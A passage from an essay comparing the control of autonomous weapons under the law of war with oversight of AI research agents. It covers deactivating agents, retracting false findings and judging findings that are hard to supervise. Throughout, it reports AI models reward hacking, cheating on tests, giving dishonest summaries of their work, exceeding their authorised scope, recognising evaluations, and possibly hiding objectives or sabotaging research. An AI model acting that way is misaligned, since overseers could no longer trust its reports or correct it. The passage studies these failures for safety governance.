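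Both cases are also reasons for independent review. McKenzie advised on discipline for a strike that McKenzie had commanded, and Poldermans chaired the group that assessed Poldermans's own trials. A laboratory should keep the people who produced a finding out of the decision to rely on it and out of any inquiry into what went wrong.

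## Stopping an attack and withdrawing a finding

Besides inquiries after something has gone wrong, the law of war requires people to keep checking an attack after they have decided on it, and to stop it if they were mistaken. Condition 4 on the states' list adds that there must be a way to deactivate an autonomous weapon. A laboratory would like the same powers over research. It can halt a research agent, but it is much harder to stop a false finding that other people already use.

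### Stopping a weapon in time

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires a mistaken attack to be cancelled or suspended. The ICRC concludes in its October 2025 paper that instructions given before an attack can't satisfy this duty by themselves, because the duty continues while the attack is under way. It therefore wants designers to build autonomous weapons so that a user can monitor the situation, step in and deactivate the weapon in time.

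Humans already normally supervise autonomous weapons as they operate, but a weapon may select and strike targets faster than anyone can react. The ICRC argues that the law may require an attacker to use a slower weapon if doing so is feasible and would let a human prevent civilian harm.

Self-destruction and self-neutralisation are for weapons that nobody can reach. A 1907 convention on sea mines already required some mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if each submunition can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The ICRC wants such a mechanism in any autonomous weapon that its user can't deactivate, plus a backup that shuts the weapon down when it no longer serves its military purpose. The December text from the GGE on LAWS is looser, because its "and/or" would allow a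 weapon that destroys itself after an hour even if no human could stop it before then.

Suppose a drone is circling above a road, looking for military trucks, when its operator sees a school bus join the convoy. The operator deactivates the drone, and it drops into a field. This works because there was a last moment to intervene before the harm, the problem was visible by then, and the switch ended the danger. In war, these are not always all present. In Kabul, the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed. Still, the intervention conditions assume that all three usually exist or that designers can supply them.

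### Switching off a research agent

A research agent is in most respects easier to stop than a drone, because it runs on computers that the laboratory owns or rents, and stopping them doesn't make an aircraft crash. If the agent is deleting files or probing another company's network, halting it prevents further damage, as long as the laboratory also halts any copies, helpers and scheduled jobs. A laboratory can adopt this part of condition 4 without changes.

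Watching the agent live is less useful. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, consider language models that change the code of complex systems. Tests can check the changes, but watching them in real time is of little use, because even the people developing the system often don't understand what a change will do. A supervisor watching an agent build the deception monitor would probably notice if it started deleting files, but could watch for ten hours without noticing that the test's staged deceptions were nothing like real ones.

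Switching off an agent has no effect on findings it has already released. In the earlier example, an agent ran for 30 minutes, and 62 works came to rely on the mistaken claim about the monitor. If the laboratory shuts the agent down a month later, it prevents the agent from making more mistakes, but all 62 works still rely on the claim.

| What intervention needs | Supervised drone | Agent at work | Released finding |
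|---|---|---|---|
| A last moment before harm | Just before the strike | Before each harmful action | A different moment for each use |
| A sign visible by then | Often, if someone is looking | Often for damage to computers, seldom for mistakes in the research | Often only after others have relied on it |
| A switch that ends the danger | Yes | Yes, for the agent's own actions | No |

### Where the sign comes from

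Reviewers usually stop findings that look false, so the error in a released finding tends to become apparent only later, when somebody builds on the finding and gets a result that makes no sense. The people who discover the mistake have therefore often already relied on it.

Suppose that each work relying on the monitoring claim has a 2% chance of exposing the mistake in it, independently of the others. After two rounds there are 6 such works, and the chance that at least one has exposed the mistake is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%. After five rounds there are 62 works and the chance is 71%, which leaves a 29% chance that all 62 depend on a false claim without anyone knowing.

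Researchers can also rely on a claim for a long time without their work testing it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century despite a lack of evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it.

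Mistakes by research agents may be harder to spot than mistakes by people, partly because training on human approval removes only the errors that human judges notice. Agents also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model detect that it is being tested. The mistake is easy to correct, but a reviewer who would never make it might not think to check for it.

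A laboratory could look for a mistake before later work happens to expose it, by having other agents repeat an important experiment with different data and methods as soon as others begin to rely on it. If this raised the chance that each later work exposes the mistake from 2% to 10%, the chance of catching it within the first 6 works would rise from 11% to 47%. The gain would be smaller if the agents shared the blind spot that caused the mistake, which is a good reason to use different models for the repeats.

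### How well withdrawal works

Science's nearest equivalent to deactivation is retraction, a journal's public statement that readers should no longer rely on a paper. A retraction doesn't change the works that have already used the paper. Somebody has to hear about it, work out whether it matters to each work and correct the ones it affects.

Medicine offers good evidence on how often this goes wrong, because when researchers combine trials, others can recalculate the results. A systematic review collects the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. In the VITALITY study (*BMJ*, 2025), Xu and colleagues took 1,330 retracted randomised trials from the Retraction Watch database, searched for works citing them, and found 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one in a meta-analysis. They then repeated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the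 retracted trials.

The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, so a treatment that had seemed to help now seemed to harm, or the reverse. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Xu and colleagues also identified 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted, and found that 157 guideline documents had used evidence from those reviews.

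Not all of the 16.0% is distortion, because removing even a sound trial leaves less data and more uncertainty, which would make some results lose significance. The study doesn't show how many patients received worse treatment because of the distortion. But it does show that false or doubtful findings reached guidelines two steps removed from the original trials, which readers of the guidelines would have had little reason to look up.

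Retraction is slow and changes less than one might hope. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013), Steen, Casadevall and Fang examined 2,047 retracted articles and found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction. For *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and found that only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the other authors may have finished writing before the retraction was announced, and some may have cited the paper only in passing, but these reasons probably don't explain most of the remaining 94.6%.

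The delay and the VITALITY figures both come from papers that somebody caught. Suppose that journals publish 100 false findings, retract 20 of them after an average of three years, and never discover the other 80. A study of retractions would report an average delay of three years and miss the other 80. No one can estimate the 80 from the 20, because the findings that people catch may differ from the rest. For example, fraud with impossible numbers may be easier to catch than an honest mistake in a plausible experiment.

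The delay looks even shorter for recent papers. Steen and colleagues found that it averaged 50 months for articles published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become faster, but the study could include an article from 2010 only if a journal retracted it within about two years, so slower retractions of recent articles were missing. A retraction also doesn't prove that a paper was wrong, since journals retract papers for plagiarism or missing ethical approval too.

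### Reaching everyone who relied on a finding

A laboratory could do better than medical journals by planning in advance how to withdraw findings. The main choice is whether news of a withdrawal passes from one work to the next, as the finding did, or goes directly to everyone from a central register. For the 62 works, suppose each step has the same probability of success, meaning that the people responsible for a work hear the news and act on it. If the news passes from work to work, one failure also cuts off everyone further along.

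| Chance that each step succeeds | Works corrected if the news passes from work to work | Works corrected if a register contacts each one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 62 | 31 of 62 |
| 70% | 15 of 62 | 43 of 62 |
| 90% | 40 of 62 | 56 of 62 |

Even when nine steps out of ten succeed, passing the news along fails to reach 22 works, while using the register fails to reach 6. The shared store of findings described in the discussion of limits on use could keep such a register, since it would already record what each agent had read. It could also stop supplying the withdrawn finding, whether or not anyone read a notice. But outside the laboratory, the register would list only users who had identified themselves.

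People who learn that a finding has been withdrawn still have to decide what to do about the works that rely on it. In EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari contrasts a missile launcher, which a missile needs in order to fire, with a military weather station, whose data is useful to a missile battery but not essential. Works can rely on a finding in either way. In the VITALITY study, most meta-analyses kept their direction and significance without the retracted trial, so automatically withdrawing every dependent work would mean withdrawing a lot of sound research. It would be better to suspend the works that support serious decisions until someone has checked them, and only flag the others.

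Expiry dates, suggested earlier as a limit on use, are the counterpart of self-neutralisation and need no notice. A false finding eventually drops out of use even if nobody discovers that it is false, provided nobody renews it without a proper test. But true findings would expire too, and each new test costs money. Expiry dates therefore make most sense for findings that serious decisions depend on, just as armies need self-neutralisation most for weapons that would otherwise remain dangerous after everyone has left.

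### More time to correct mistakes

So far research compares badly with weapons, but it has a large advantage. People can often correct a false finding before it hurts anyone, whereas nobody can undo a death. A mistaken claim about a monitoring method does no harm until it affects later work and decisions, and people may catch the mistake at any of those steps. A laboratory may therefore have months to correct a finding, while a drone operator may have only seconds to stop an attack.

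Human intervention can therefore come later in research than in an attack. Doctors, for example, can at least stop prescribing a drug when the finding that supported it is withdrawn. A laboratory that insisted on catching every mistake before release would work much more slowly, and would lose the help of people trying to use the findings, who are often the most likely to notice mistakes. It would usually do better to release findings with a label showing how well they have been tested, and save the strictest checks for decisions that are hard to reverse.

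Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of correction works in most fields, though better in physics, where researchers can test hypotheses easily, than in psychology, where they often can't. They add that a field doesn't necessarily become steadily more reliable, so at a given moment most of its accepted results could be wrong without anyone being able to tell.

The extra time to withdraw a finding also helps only if somebody uses it. European doctors kept a strong recommendation based partly on the DECREASE trials for almost three years after the misconduct became public. And withdrawing a finding does not protect against it if it is dangerous because it is correct.

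### When the first sign is the disaster

AI safety research has much less of this advantage. Someone trying to make a model more capable can train it, test it and see whether its score improved. No equally safe test shows whether the model would do serious harm, so a developer may deploy a misaligned model before anyone discovers that the safety assessment was too optimistic. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that the field can't rely on correcting its mistakes afterwards.

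Correction may then also become harder, because the misaligned model would help assess its successor and could sabotage research that might expose it. Militaries, by contrast, don't normally use a weapon to help investigate its own strike.

This limit doesn't apply to every finding in AI safety. Researchers could try a monitoring method on a weaker model and discover that it fails, long before anyone uses the method to justify a release. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can also offer it to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Such a trial is worth doing and should catch models that misbehave openly, but a model that is hiding its objective has a strong reason to behave well during the trial. A developer can't withdraw a model at all once it has published the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

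Deploying a powerful model therefore resembles a strike more closely than ordinary research does. A committee can still refuse at the last moment before possible harm, but the sign that the assessment is wrong may not be visible by then. The committee should ask which mistakes would show up only after deployment, and require separate evidence that they haven't been made. It shouldn't approve a doubtful assessment on the ground that science corrects itself.

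### Is it still control?

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. The people and mechanisms that run a system exercise control before or during its operation. Oversight is a governance function, a review of what the system has done, or both. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight often detects them, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid them next time. Deactivating a drone is control, while retracting a paper looks like oversight, as do audits, investigations and legal liability.

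By this distinction, most of what a laboratory can do about a finding after releasing it is oversight. But whether an action is oversight or control depends partly on what counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a person at the end who rejects faulty products. The inspector provides oversight if the system is the line, because the machine has already finished its work, but is part of the control if the system is the whole factory, because the faulty product never leaves it.

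The same applies to the deception monitor. A reviewer who examines the claim after the agent has finished is overseeing the agent. If the system is the laboratory, a reviewer who can keep the claim out of the shared store is helping to control what the laboratory releases. A committee that refuses to let the claim support a model's release also exercises control, even if the research ended a year ago, because it acts before the decision that could do harm.

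Manheim and Homewood say that managers choose where to draw this boundary, and that the choice can affect how they run the system. The choice could also make weak arrangements sound strong. For example, a laboratory might draw the boundary around the whole scientific community and describe journal retractions as part of its control. To prevent this, a regulator can ask who can block a particular use of a particular finding, and how. Someone may be able to block a use inside the laboratory, but no one can stop a stranger who downloaded the paper last year from using the finding.

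Relying on oversight doesn't remove the need for control, either. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight can prevent a failure only if some form of control is available to act on what it finds. An audit might discover that the monitoring claim is false, but this won't prevent a failure unless somebody can then stop the claim's use. The auditors also have to understand the research well enough to recognise a mistake. According to Manheim and Homewood, further review can make up for a reviewer's slips, but not for a lack of the understanding needed to find a certain kind of failure. For example, adding more auditors won't help catch a leaked file name if none of them know that models can recognise tests.

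In AI research, people are therefore left mostly with oversight of findings and control over some of the decisions that rely on them. This is less control than a drone operator has over a drone. It may be enough when mistakes cause harm slowly and people can reverse them, but not for deploying a model that might be dangerous, because that requires control before the decision is made.

### Verdict on intervention

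Live supervision and timely deactivation also apply to a research agent while it is working. But they can't stop a false finding once other works rely on it. This limit is structural, because sending home a human researcher who had made the same mistake would still leave all 62 works relying on the finding.

Slowing research down wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of works that rely on a mistaken finding before someone notices the mistake. If each dependent work has a 2% chance of exposing it, there is a 29% chance that nobody has noticed after 62 works, whether those works take five weeks or five years. People with more time might check more carefully and raise the 2%, but the evidence of a mistake would still usually come from work that had already relied on the finding.

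Journals took 33 months on average to withdraw a finding after publication, and this delay is partly a speed failure. Fewer than three rounds of work that builds on the finding fit into that time if each takes a year, but about 143 fit if research agents finish one every week. The journals' procedures are therefore too slow for a laboratory using such agents, which should be able to suspend a doubtful finding within hours while people investigate.

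The duty to cancel an attack also applies to research, but in a different form. Anyone who bases a consequential decision on research should have to reopen it when an important finding behind it fails, and the laboratory should keep a register so that it can notify them when this happens. Findings that support such decisions should also expire unless someone retests them. A committee deciding whether to deploy a potentially dangerous model should not rely on any of these measures to remedy a mistaken approval.

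## The standard a human judges by, and why a human must judge

A person who can stop an attack or refuse a finding still needs a standard for telling good ones from bad ones. Condition 1 on the states' list takes that standard from the law of war. The December draft also mentioned ethics, and many supporters of that wording believe a machine should not decide to kill a person. The condition therefore depends on a standard that exists before anyone has to judge, and on a moral reason for a human to do the judging. It is not obvious that research has either.

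### Three rules for judging an attack

The law of war gives a commander three main rules. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon and giving a warning when circumstances permit.

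Commanders must apply these rules using the information reasonably available to them at the time, as the ICRC explains in its October 2025 paper. If a commander makes every feasible check on a building before attacking it, and it still turns out to be an unmarked clinic, the attack was a terrible mistake but not necessarily a crime. This part of the standard suits research well. Doctors who followed the 2009 guideline on beta-blockers had no way to inspect the data behind it, so it would be unfair to blame them for trusting that data.

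The rules still leave a lot to judgement. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The thief loses a civilian's protection for as long as the theft lasts if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell the weapons, and a sensor would record the same movements in both cases.

Proportionality is harder still, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia thought that a seasoned commander would probably weigh lives against advantage differently from a lawyer who works on human rights. States also disagree about how much of an operation to count when they measure the advantage. Several, including Germany and the United Kingdom, count the advantage from the whole attack. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes belong to one concerted attack with definite limits.

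Suppose destroying a radar would kill four civilians. If other radars would cover the gap, the strike by itself achieves little and the deaths look excessive. But if the strike is one of twelve simultaneous strikes that together blind the enemy's air defences, a commander could reasonably judge that the deaths are not excessive.

The law gives commanders an agreed question and accepts a range of reasonable answers, so it would be wrong to say that war has clear rules and research has vague ones. Accepting a range is tolerable for proportionality because it is partly a question of values, and no later discovery could reveal the correct way to weigh a radar against four lives. But whether an AI model is hiding an objective is a question of fact, and even a reasonable committee can get it wrong.

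### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following Jan Leike, place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on what is correct. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

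People can do some fuzzy tasks very well. They recognise buses in pictures, for example, though it is hard to write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, which Bowkis and colleagues define as those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The claim that a monitoring method catches nearly all of an AI model's deceptions involves all three kinds of task.

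| Question about the monitor | Kind of task | How a reviewer can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the program count the flagged transcripts correctly? | Crisp | Run it again |
| Is the model lying in this transcript? | Fuzzy, but often easy to supervise | Read it and compare answers with other readers |
| Do the staged deceptions resemble those a dangerous model would attempt? | Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Think about it, with no reliable way to check |

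The important word in the definition is "systematically", because extra reviewers can correct random mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose nine reviewers each judge a finding correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. But if the finding contains a kind of mistake that people tend to find convincing, so that each reviewer is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right about 10% of the time, and adding more reviewers will make the vote even less accurate.

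A single finding can therefore be wrong and still pass a careful review, which is a separate problem from that of combining several sound findings. This can happen even with tasks that look crisp. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. A reviewer who only reruns the code will repeat all of these choices.

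Future agents may also defend their findings with concepts that no human can follow. The ICRC says that using a weapon its user can't understand, predict or explain is like firing blind, and condition 7 required weapons to be explainable for the same reason. A committee that approved a model because of an argument nobody understood would be in much the same position, unless it could independently check the conclusion, as a mathematician can with a machine-checked proof.

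### How often research agents get things wrong

AI developers publish some relevant rates in system cards, the technical reports that accompany their models. Bowkis and colleagues cite two cards from spring 2026. *Reward Hacking* summarises the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) covers a card from June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of that model, gives a newer result.

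| Model | What the test counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attempts to cheat on impossible coding tasks | 45% | Bowkis and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | False claims to have completed an impossible coding task | 29% | Bowkis and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating on impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% with an instruction not to | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Dishonest summaries of coding work | 4.6% | Digital Applied |
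| GPT-6 Astra | Going beyond the authorised scope of a difficult or impossible task | 0% | OpenAI |

The newer models do much better than some of their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of dishonest summaries was 65.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards. But the table's rows measure different things, so they don't show a steady fall from 45% to zero. Models are also far more likely to cheat on impossible tasks than in ordinary work.

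The number of times a developer ran each test also matters. A model that misbehaves in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 trials in a test. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the GPT-6 Astra card omits even the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

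A rule-maker most needs to know how often a research agent's findings are false, and none of these rates measures that. Researchers could measure it for crisp tasks. For tasks that are hard to supervise, they would need reliable answers to check the findings against, and those tasks are hard to supervise because such answers are lacking.

Even when a count is correct, people may disagree about what it means. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that OpenAI was not justified in treating some of the model's better behaviour as good news, when it might be a warning sign. A model could behave well because it has good aims or because it recognises a test. Anthropic tried to measure this for Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts,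 compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. So humans still have to interpret the tests that are supposed to supply a standard.

### When a benchmark supplies the standard

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which shows how far research agents can get when someone has set the standard in advance. They built the agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to find training methods that make other AI models behave better.

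The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour. These were agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy), obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), following instructions hidden in data (prompt injection), seeking power, deceiving, making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination), showing social bias, violating privacy, exploiting a proxy for the real goal (reward hacking) and concealing uncertainty.

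For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined. The agents saw one another's scores and code before trying again.

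The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If a model is honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%, so it scores 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls sharply if they neglect any one benchmark. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.40 but a geometric mean of only 0.15.

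For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they improved behaviour in almost all of the open-ended conversations Chen and colleagues used as a further test. Improvements from optimising for a single benchmark did not carry over, so the success depended on having several good benchmarks.

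For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

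The comparison wasn't equal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and they may not have been the strongest in the field. The agents' best result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would look about 5 points better than it really was. But the improvement on the unseen benchmark is hard to explain by luck, and these agents can clearly do useful safety research of this kind.

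They also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% is probably the nearest thing to an error rate for real research agents, though it leaves out honest mistakes and any cheating the monitor missed.

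The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, "not a fallible human". The paper refers to evaluations specified in advance instead of open-ended human judgement. This wording is more accurate because fallible humans still chose the ten problems and decided which benchmarks were good enough to represent them. On some benchmarks, another AI model does the grading.

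A benchmark therefore works rather like a weapon's target profile. A person approves it beforehand, and the machine then pursues whatever fits it. If the benchmark for deception misses the most dangerous kind of lie, the agents will produce a model that scores well but still tells that kind of lie. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they checked general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

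Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to design their own measures of safety. Any flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that optimises for it. A laboratory can reasonably let agents search for methods without a human judging each one, but people should keep approving the benchmarks.

### People judge ordinary science fairly well

Carlsmith is more optimistic about human judgement. Most work in physics and biology has no simple score, yet these sciences have made clear progress and experts have often agreed. Carlsmith credits experiments, which keep correcting bad ideas, and formal methods such as mathematics. Much safety research also uses these methods. It may even have an advantage over biology, because researchers can examine a model's internals and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

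This is a good reply to the claim that people can't judge AI research at all. A reviewer can ask for another experiment, and if the monitor fails on a second model, everyone can see it. However, people usually judge work partly by what they know about its author. Carlsmith's example is an employer who can catch an employee's accidental bugs but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden, so the employer also needs some reason to believe that the employee is trying to write good code. Such reasons may be harder to find for an AI, in which case reviewers have to scrutinize the work itself more closely.

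Carlsmith's optimism doesn't extend to conceptual work. Every safety assessment involves some, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mostly about how much the easier research can help with the harder kind. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether help from AI lets those people spot them. A laboratory could test its review committee the same way. If members catch only 6 of 20 planted mistakes, their approval is weak evidence, however long they deliberated. A high score would be less informative than a low one, since people can only plant mistakes they have already thought of.

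### Why a machine should not decide to kill

Some people would object to an autonomous weapon even if it applied all three rules better than any soldier, usually on the grounds of human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made an influential version of this argument in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that before taking a life, someone should consider whether to do so and accept responsibility for the loss. In his view, a machine can't do this. It compares sensor readings with a profile, so it treats the person as an object to be processed, even if the person is a lawful target and would have died anyway. This is close to Amoroso and Tamburrini's idea that a moral agent should make such decisions.

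One leading objection is that war already kills people without anyone considering them individually. Amanda Sharkey, in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), accepts that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but argues that other weapons do so too. An artillery crew may shell a trench 20 km away without knowing who is in it, and a landmine explodes without anyone considering the victim. Sharkey concludes that opponents of autonomous weapons shouldn't rely on dignity alone.

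A defender of the dignity argument can reply that the artillery crew at least decided to fire on that trench at that time, and that landmines are a reason to worry about such weapons, not to excuse them. But as the ICRC stresses, a human also decides to activate an autonomous weapon. The difference is how much that human knows about who will die, which is a matter of degree. Sharkey's conclusion therefore seems right, and it allows dignity to be one reason among several.

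The ICRC has called since 2021 for new rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. Its 2025 paper mentions ethical arguments for the ban without discussing them, and relies mainly on the rule of distinction. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look, to a sensor, much like one about to aim. A wounded soldier can become a protected person within seconds. The user can't assess any of this when activating the weapon. The call for a ban would therefore still have a strong basis even if the dignity argument failed.

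### Research usually has no target

The dignity argument is about a machine selecting and killing a particular person. A research agent that reports on a monitoring method does not select anyone to kill. Its mistake may eventually contribute to someone's death, as the DECREASE trials may have done, but no human or machine decides along the way that this person should die. People harmed by a false finding have a serious complaint, but it is about carelessness or unfair risk, and it would be the same if a human had made the mistake.

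There are exceptions near the boundary, such as when an agent chooses which patients in an experiment receive a dangerous treatment, or develops the profile a weapon uses to recognise enemy soldiers. In these cases the moral reason applies to the experiment or the weapon, and the rules for both already give people a claim to human consideration. These cases don't mean that a human has to approve every finding about chemistry or computer security.

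### Deciding how much evidence is enough

An argument from the philosophy of science might bring morality back into every finding. Richard Rudner set it out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The drug claim needs stronger evidence because a mistake could kill someone. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves a value judgement. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

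A simple calculation makes the point. Let *L* be the loss from relying on a claim that is false, and *G* the loss from refusing to rely on one that is true. Relying on the claim has the lower expected loss only if the probability that it is true exceeds

*L* ÷ (*L* + *G*).

If a laboratory uses the monitor to sort customer complaints, the loss from a mistake may equal the loss from delay, and any probability above 50% is enough. If the laboratory uses it to justify releasing a dangerous model, the loss from a mistake might be 999 times the loss from delay, and the probability would have to exceed 99.9%. Evidence that makes the claim 95% likely would therefore justify the first use but not the second. Experiments on the monitor cannot determine how much worse a mistake would be than a delay.

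Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report that the claim is 95% likely and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Jeffrey adds that scientists could not set the right threshold anyway, since the same hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and a mistake could do more harm in some than in others. The two uses of the monitor are an example. This variation is also a good reason to require human judgement at each consequential decision to rely on a finding, because nobody knows how much harm a mistake would do until that decision arises.

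But scientists can't keep values out of the 95% entirely. Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that value judgments enter earlier, when researchers set statistical thresholds, classify their data and interpret the results. In one of her cases, experts examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting a borderline slide as cancerous could lead to unnecessary regulation, and not counting it could endanger public health. The probability the decision-maker receives depends on which risk the expert preferred to take.

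The agent that dropped 30 ambiguous cases from its test of the monitor made the same kind of choice. Even if no rule forbade changing the test, this was a poor choice for a monitor that protects against disaster, because dropping unclear cases makes an unsafe monitor look safe. An agent may make hundreds of smaller choices like this in one project, and nobody will notice most of them.

Douglas's position is therefore the more convincing one in this debate, though it supports a weaker conclusion than the dignity argument does. Inductive risk shows that research needs value judgements, but not that a human has to make each one. People can decide in advance that ambiguous cases count as failures whenever a finding concerns safety, and an agent can apply that rule thousands of times. People should set the rule because it determines how much danger others must live with, and those others need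 someone who can explain the choice and answer for it.

A laboratory can put this into practice without reviewing every finding. Agents would have to list the choices that could change a result and report the result under each alternative. Before seeing the evidence, the people responsible for a consequential decision would write down how likely a claim must be for them to act on it, and who would suffer if it were false. When the decision is whether to release a powerful model, many of the people who would suffer are outside the laboratory, which is a good argument for giving a regulator a say in how likely the claim must be.

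### Verdict on the standard and the moral reason

The requirement to judge by a standard that exists beforehand also applies to crisp tasks and to ordinary empirical work that people can test again. Where benchmarks supply the standard, the requirement changes, and people judge the benchmarks instead of each result. For tasks that are hard to supervise, the requirement fails, and the failure is structural as far as anyone can now tell. Suppose an agent produced one finding a year about how a much more capable model would behave. A committee could study it for the whole year and still share the flaw that makes the wrong answer convincing. More time would help only if somebody used it to invent a better test, as Carlsmith hopes. Until such a test exists, a committee should treat its own confidence in such a finding as weak evidence, and require more evidence from other sources before it approves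 anything irreversible.

The belief that a machine should not decide to kill gives no general reason for humans to judge research findings, because a research agent has no target. Slowing the agent down would not change this either. Humans still have a duty to decide how much risk of error other people should bear. That duty belongs to whoever decides to rely on a finding and to whoever sets the rules for how agents handle doubtful data.

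## Cases that share features of both

Most comparisons so far have been between a single missile strike and a research finding that spreads quietly for years. The differences may come from those two examples more than from war and research in general. If so, a rule-maker should look at an activity's features before asking which field it belongs to. Six features have mattered most.

- **Bounded:** before acting, someone can work out roughly the worst that could happen.
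- **Immediate:** the effects follow within hours or days.
- **Visible:** people can see the effects when they happen.
- **Traceable:** investigators can connect particular effects to the act and to the people behind it.
- **Stoppable:** someone can end the danger after the act has begun.
- **Agreed standard:** people have settled beforehand how to tell a right decision from a wrong one.

### Landmines

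The ICRC counts mines triggered by their victims as "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because they detect a person or an object and explode without human intervention. Armies have therefore used a simple kind of autonomous weapon for more than a century.

A mine's blast is small and happens where the mine lies. But the soldier who buries it can't know who will step on it or when. It may explode decades later, after the war has ended, the unit has disbanded and the map of the minefield has been lost. Suppose an army lays 1,000 mines, and each has a 2% chance of exploding each year. About 20 explode in the first year and about 332 within twenty years. If every mine deactivated after four months, only about 7 would ever explode.

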